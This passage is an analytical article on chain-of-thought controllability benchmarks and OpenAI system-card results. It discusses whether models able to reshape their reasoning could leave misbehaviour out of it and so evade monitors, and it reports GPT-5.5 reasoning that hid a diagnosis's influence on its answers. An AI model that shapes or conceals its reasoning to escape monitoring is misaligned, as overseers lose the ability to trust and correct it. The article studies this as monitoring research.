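Larger models complied somewhat more often in two families of open models, although the gains shrank at the largest sizes. Reinforcement learning reduced compliance. OLMo-3-7B's controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during training on mathematics. This fits the suggestion that rewarding only the answer makes reasoning harder to direct, but OpenAI says it doesn't yet understand the cause. Controllability was also lower on harder problems and when models reasoned for longer.

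Length alone could lower the score. Suppose a model keeps to a rule in 99 percent of its sentences, and lapses are independent. A chain of 100 sentences would then comply throughout about 37 percent of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>), and a chain of 500 sentences less than 1 percent of the time. A model that learned to reason more briefly would therefore seem more controllable even if it followed rules no better.

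OpenAI therefore reports controllability for chains of a given length. It began with OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), and the card for GPT-5.5 uses a different length:

| Length of the reasoning | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 characters (GPT-5.4 card) | 0.2% | 0.3% | not given |
| 50,000 characters (GPT-5.5 card) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

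OpenAI takes the second row as evidence that GPT-5.5 is less able to reshape its reasoning than earlier models. But the differences are only a few chains in a thousand, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 swap order between the two rows. The figures also don't fit the calculation that assumes independent lapses, which predicts far less compliance at five times the length. Perhaps the models follow the rule throughout a few chains and never in the rest, but rates this close to zero are weak evidence for any pattern.

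Scores near zero may no longer describe the newest models. Forkast, a news site, reports that controllability rose from 16.1 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 percent in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. These figures can't be compared with those in the table without knowing which tasks and lengths they cover. But if they are even roughly right, the March results are a poor guide to how current models respond when told how to reason.

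### Obedience as a goal or a warning sign

Kwon and colleagues consider low adherence a defect. They want users to be able to guide how a model thinks, for example by having it list its steps in a form a program can check. They expect this to make reasoning easier to audit and to reduce the risk that a model reaches correct answers through undesirable shortcuts.

OpenAI calls low controllability "a feature, not a bug". Developers read chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to leave them out. On this view, Astra's higher score would be bad news. OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously, but its evidence so far comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

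These aims may conflict less than they appear to, because following rules about reasoning may not be a single ability. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found different results for rules about leaving something out than for rules about adding something or changing the style. Their results also suggest that current scores may understate how much control models have. A user who wants numbered steps or reasoning in Spanish needs control over additions and style, while the worry about monitoring is largely about omissions. Developers might therefore be able to train control over additions and style without also training control over omissions. The fine-tuning in ReasonIF doesn't show whether this is possible, because it mixed both kinds of rule.

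### Why rules about commas say little about strategies

ReasonIF and CoT-Control mostly test surface features, such as the number of commas, because a program can check these much more easily than it can determine whether a model looked for a contradiction. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only single, easily verified instructions, and OpenAI says that its narrow set of rules could make controllability look either higher or lower than it is.

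Low scores on these tests are weak evidence that models ignore prescribed strategies, because writing in capitals has nothing to do with solving a problem and is unlike most of the reasoning a model has learned to produce. By contrast, models often suppose that a statement is true and trace the consequences without being told to. When Zhang and colleagues labelled answers to logic puzzles by hand, they found that models used every strategy more often when told to.

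A high score wouldn't show that a model follows strategies either. A model could learn to put the headings "Supposition" and "Contradiction" in its reasoning, as reliably as it might learn to leave out commas, without ever testing a supposition. To measure adherence to a strategy, a labeller has to judge what the steps do. For supposition following, that would mean checking that the model worked out what followed from its assumption.

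### Does the compliant reasoning produce the answer?

Even if all the prescribed steps are present and valid, the model may have reached its answer in some other way. ReasonIF and CoT-Control check only the text, so they don't test for this.

OpenAI's system cards provide some of the most recent evidence, which concerns reasoning with no prescribed form. In one test, GPT-5.5 answered health questions that included the patient's own diagnosis. Its reasoning treated the diagnosis with caution, often raised the possibility that it was a trap, and didn't visibly cite it as evidence. Across many answers, however, the model was more likely to choose the patient's diagnosis. OpenAI concludes that the reasoning had become less faithful to what influenced the answer.

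GPT-5.4 may sometimes have overstated its use of hints. In a test, its reasoning often mentioned a hint and appeared to use it, but the grader didn't find that the hint had biased the answer. OpenAI can't rule out overstatement in some of these cases, but thinks the grader probably missed subtle effects in many of them.

Another reason for caution is that models comply more on easy problems. The CoT-Control researchers suggest that this is because models can solve these problems without writing out the reasoning, which leaves the text easier to shape. If so, compliance is highest on the problems where the written reasoning has the least effect on the answer. For example, a model might follow a prescribed strategy perfectly on the problem about Olivia's bagels because it would have answered $8 whatever it wrote.

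Researchers could test whether a model relies on the prescribed steps it writes by planting mistakes in them, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did in their study of splitting questions into sub-questions. They found that answers depended more on the written steps when questions were split up. But a program kept the sub-questions in separate contexts, so the finding doesn't show that just asking a model to follow a strategy would have the same effect.

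In the truth-teller puzzle, for example, a researcher could edit the supposition-following solution so that assuming A lies no longer leads to a contradiction, then let the model continue. If the model relies on that step, it should now be more likely to answer that A lies. If it still answers that A tells the truth, it may have corrected the error, which would usually be visible in the text that follows. If that text shows no correction, the prescribed step probably had little effect on the answer.
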